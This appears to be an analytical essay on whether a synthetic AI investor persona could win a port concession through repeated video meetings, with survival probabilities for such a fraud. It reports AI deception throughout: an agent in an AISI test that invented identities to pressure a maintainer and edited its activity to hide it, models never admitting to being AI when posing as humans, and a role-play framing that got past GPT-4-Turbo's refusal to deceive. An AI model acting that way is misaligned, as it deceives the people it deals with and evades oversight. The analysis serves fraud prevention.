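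None of 46 tests failed when the persona description was supplied every time. Without it, 37 of 40 sessions failed after one or more automated status checks, but none of another 20 lost the persona when a conversation with a human in Paul's character came first. Some of the agents that failed later seemed to recover and chatted normally. When the researcher asked 18 of these who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, and most said they were Claude.

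The gang can easily fix this by supplying the description every time, but it would have to get this right in all 20 meetings. If the supposed investor introduced himself as Claude, he could not blame a bad connection. A human could read each reply before the software spoke it, but this would make the pause longer.

Officials who asked a synthetic persona whether it was an AI would probably not get a truthful answer. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each one questions such as "Are you a bot?", repeating every question 20 times. None of the replies disclosed that the persona was an AI. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse to pose as human more often. In the same researchers' week-long test, volunteers who doubted their partner usually did so because the partner seemed to know so much. A synthetic investor who could discuss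 harbour depths and local tax law without a pause might raise the same doubt, though officials could attribute that knowledge to good preparation.

### What have automated calls achieved?

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) automated a whole scam call in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They connected commercial services for telephone calls, speech recognition and speech synthesis to GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the words. The model refused when they told it to deceive people, so they told it to play a character who genuinely needed the information.

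"On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks" describes an experiment in which an AI system phoned 240 people recruited to play employees of an invented company. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among those who had received no warning and 33% among those who had received the strongest one. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

These participants were protecting fictional secrets, so the rates may be higher than a real company would see. Synthetic voices are probably no longer the weak point, because listeners did so badly in the scam-call test by Bhatti and colleagues. But no experiment described here combines a live face, a voice and months of contact. Figueiredo and colleagues tested one call per person, and Gressel and colleagues tested a week of text.

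### A model that invented people without being told to

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human maintainer refused the code.

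AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, but the test conditions made such actions more likely. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. They could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

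The false identities were accounts on a software website and needed no face or bank account. The episode lasted about four days, so it is little evidence of whether a model could keep up an investor persona for ten months. But it does suggest that a company using an AI negotiator honestly could find that the software had invented a referee or a rival bidder. In a harmless example from Anthropic, an agent arranging a day out with an employee's dog said its reply was late because it had been busy moving house.

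### How likely is he to survive 20 meetings?

If each of 20 meetings carries an independent 5% chance that someone exposes the investor, his chance of getting through all of them is about 36% (0.95^20). At 1% per meeting, his chance is 82%. If the ministry also demands a meeting in person, and that demand exposes nine personas in ten, his chance falls from 82% to 8%.

| Exposure per meeting | Survives 20 video meetings | Also survives an outside enquiry that exposes half | Survives the meetings and an in-person demand, with no enquiry |
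|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 18% | 4% |
| 1% | 82% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 10% |

The exposure rates in the table are all assumptions, but under them a gang gains little from a better deepfake once the calls are fairly safe. Cutting the risk of exposure per meeting from 1% to 0.1% raises the persona's chance of survival after an in-person demand only from 8% to 10%. Finding a convincing stand-in to appear in person would help far more.

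A fake investor who avoids exposure still has to win the concession. If one serious bid in ten succeeds, an investor with an 82% chance of getting through the calls undetected has about an 8% chance of winning. That falls to less than 1% if the ministry demands to meet him in person.

A gang could improve its chances by approaching several ministries. With ten personas, each with an 8% chance of surviving both the calls and a demand to meet in person, the chance that at least one survives is about 57%. But each persona would need its own face, company and history, and news of one exposure might prompt the other ministries to check their investors.

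### Why the meetings are not independent

The tenth meeting may be less risky for the persona than the first, because the officials have begun to trust the investor and those most likely to notice something have already done so. If every meeting carries a 5% risk of detection, 36% of personas survive 20 meetings. If instead half of all ministries would never notice anything and the other half have a 10% chance of noticing at each meeting, the average risk at the first meeting is still 5%, but 56% of personas survive all 20.

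Records have the opposite effect. After two meetings, the ministry has one pair of recordings to compare, and after 20 it has 190 pairs. An official who joins at the fifteenth meeting can read all the earlier minutes in an afternoon and has no friendship with the investor to protect.

One outside enquiry can destroy the officials' trust. A clerk can end the fraud in five minutes by phoning a port the investor claims to have managed and learning that nobody there has heard of him. The officials would then see the earlier calls differently, much as most of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers could identify the AI once they knew there was one.

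### Why it might work

It is not unusual for an investor to live abroad and prefer video calls, and the head of a large company rarely attends every meeting. A synthetic investor could hire a real law firm and real engineers to visit the port. They would have genuine passports and qualifications, and might not know that their client was invented.

People also ask fewer questions of a partner who delivers, as the North Korean programmers found. A ministry short of money may see little reason to investigate an investor whose deposit arrives on time. Once a minister has announced the new port, their officials may not want to find out that the investor is fake.

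The scheme is most believable when it has real money behind it. Suppose someone under sanctions wants the port and can pay for it, but can't use his own name. The persona would hide the owner of a working business, so there would be no missing cranes or unpaid fees to expose the deception. The owner would still have to get his money through a bank, and he could hide behind a human front man more cheaply.

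### Why it would probably fail

A concession affects many people who never join the calls, and twenty friendly meetings with the officials have no effect on them. A losing bidder has a financial reason to investigate the winner and may have the money to do it well. A bank that guarantees the investor's payments wants to know who will repay it. Auditors and journalists may ask why the ministry chose an unknown company.

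If no dredger arrives by the agreed date, the ministry will also ask why. That protects the port better than it protects anyone who has already lent money because of the contract, since the gang could be gone by then.

The persona's chances depend on what the officials are asked to sign. A memorandum or a promise of exclusive talks may need only one department's approval, and delegates of the invented state of Kailasa obtained a memorandum in Paraguay without deepfakes. A full concession normally involves banks and lawyers who make their own checks. An invented investor with no real money would be unlikely to get one without help from someone in the ministry.

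### When the official is willing

A corrupt official can award a concession to a shell company with a paid director without holding video calls, so he doesn't need a convincing fake persona.

A corrupt official could use a deepfake as an alibi. If auditors later ask why he signed the deal, he can show them a recording of a plausible investor and present himself as the victim. Investigators who find a faked call should therefore not assume that it deceived him. They would learn more by finding out who cancelled the site visit, who recommended the company and whether any money came back to him.

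His help would raise the investor's chance of surviving the meetings to close to 100% in the table. It would not stop a rival or a journalist from checking, however, and an enquiry that exposes half of all personas would still cut the investor's overall chance of avoiding exposure to about 50%.

### Would an open AI negotiator or a human agent do better?

A negotiator that admits to being an AI doesn't need to fake a face or voice, but people may offer it worse terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three, with some players labelled as AI although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group appeared to be human, as most of the group would be in negotiations at a ministry. Describing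 the AI as a human's delegate made little difference.

The average player earned less than £1 a round, so the 18% can't be applied directly to a port. An honest company would still worry about worse terms, but a gang that never planned to honour the contract could ignore them.

A shop in San Francisco provides some evidence that people will deal for months with an AI that admits to being one. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna interviewed job applicants by video with its camera off and told one who asked about the camera, "I'm an AI. I have no face." Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna never began an interview by explaining that it was an AI. Good Morning America quotes Andon's statement that Luna disclosed this "when directly asked, but didn't always lead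 with it".

Luna hired two people, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them. Andon Labs also had to sign the shop's lease, according to Moneywise. Luna was also an unreliable manager. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. Luna needed a reminder of its own rules before it fired someone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Ministry officials would be less patient with such mistakes, and would still need to know who was responsible for the software.

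For most long frauds, a human agent would serve better than either. A lawyer or local representative can meet the minister, show a genuine passport and sign under a power of attorney. If a demand to meet in person exposed nine in ten synthetic personas but only one in ten agents, a fraud with an 82% chance of surviving the calls would have a 74% chance of surviving both stages with an agent, compared with 8% with a synthetic persona. The agent could testify, as any stand-in could, but one who believes the client is genuine would have little to reveal. Ministry staff trained only to recognise deepfakes will find nothing wrong with him. To detect the fraud, they would have to ask who owns the company and then speak to someone who has done business with that owner.
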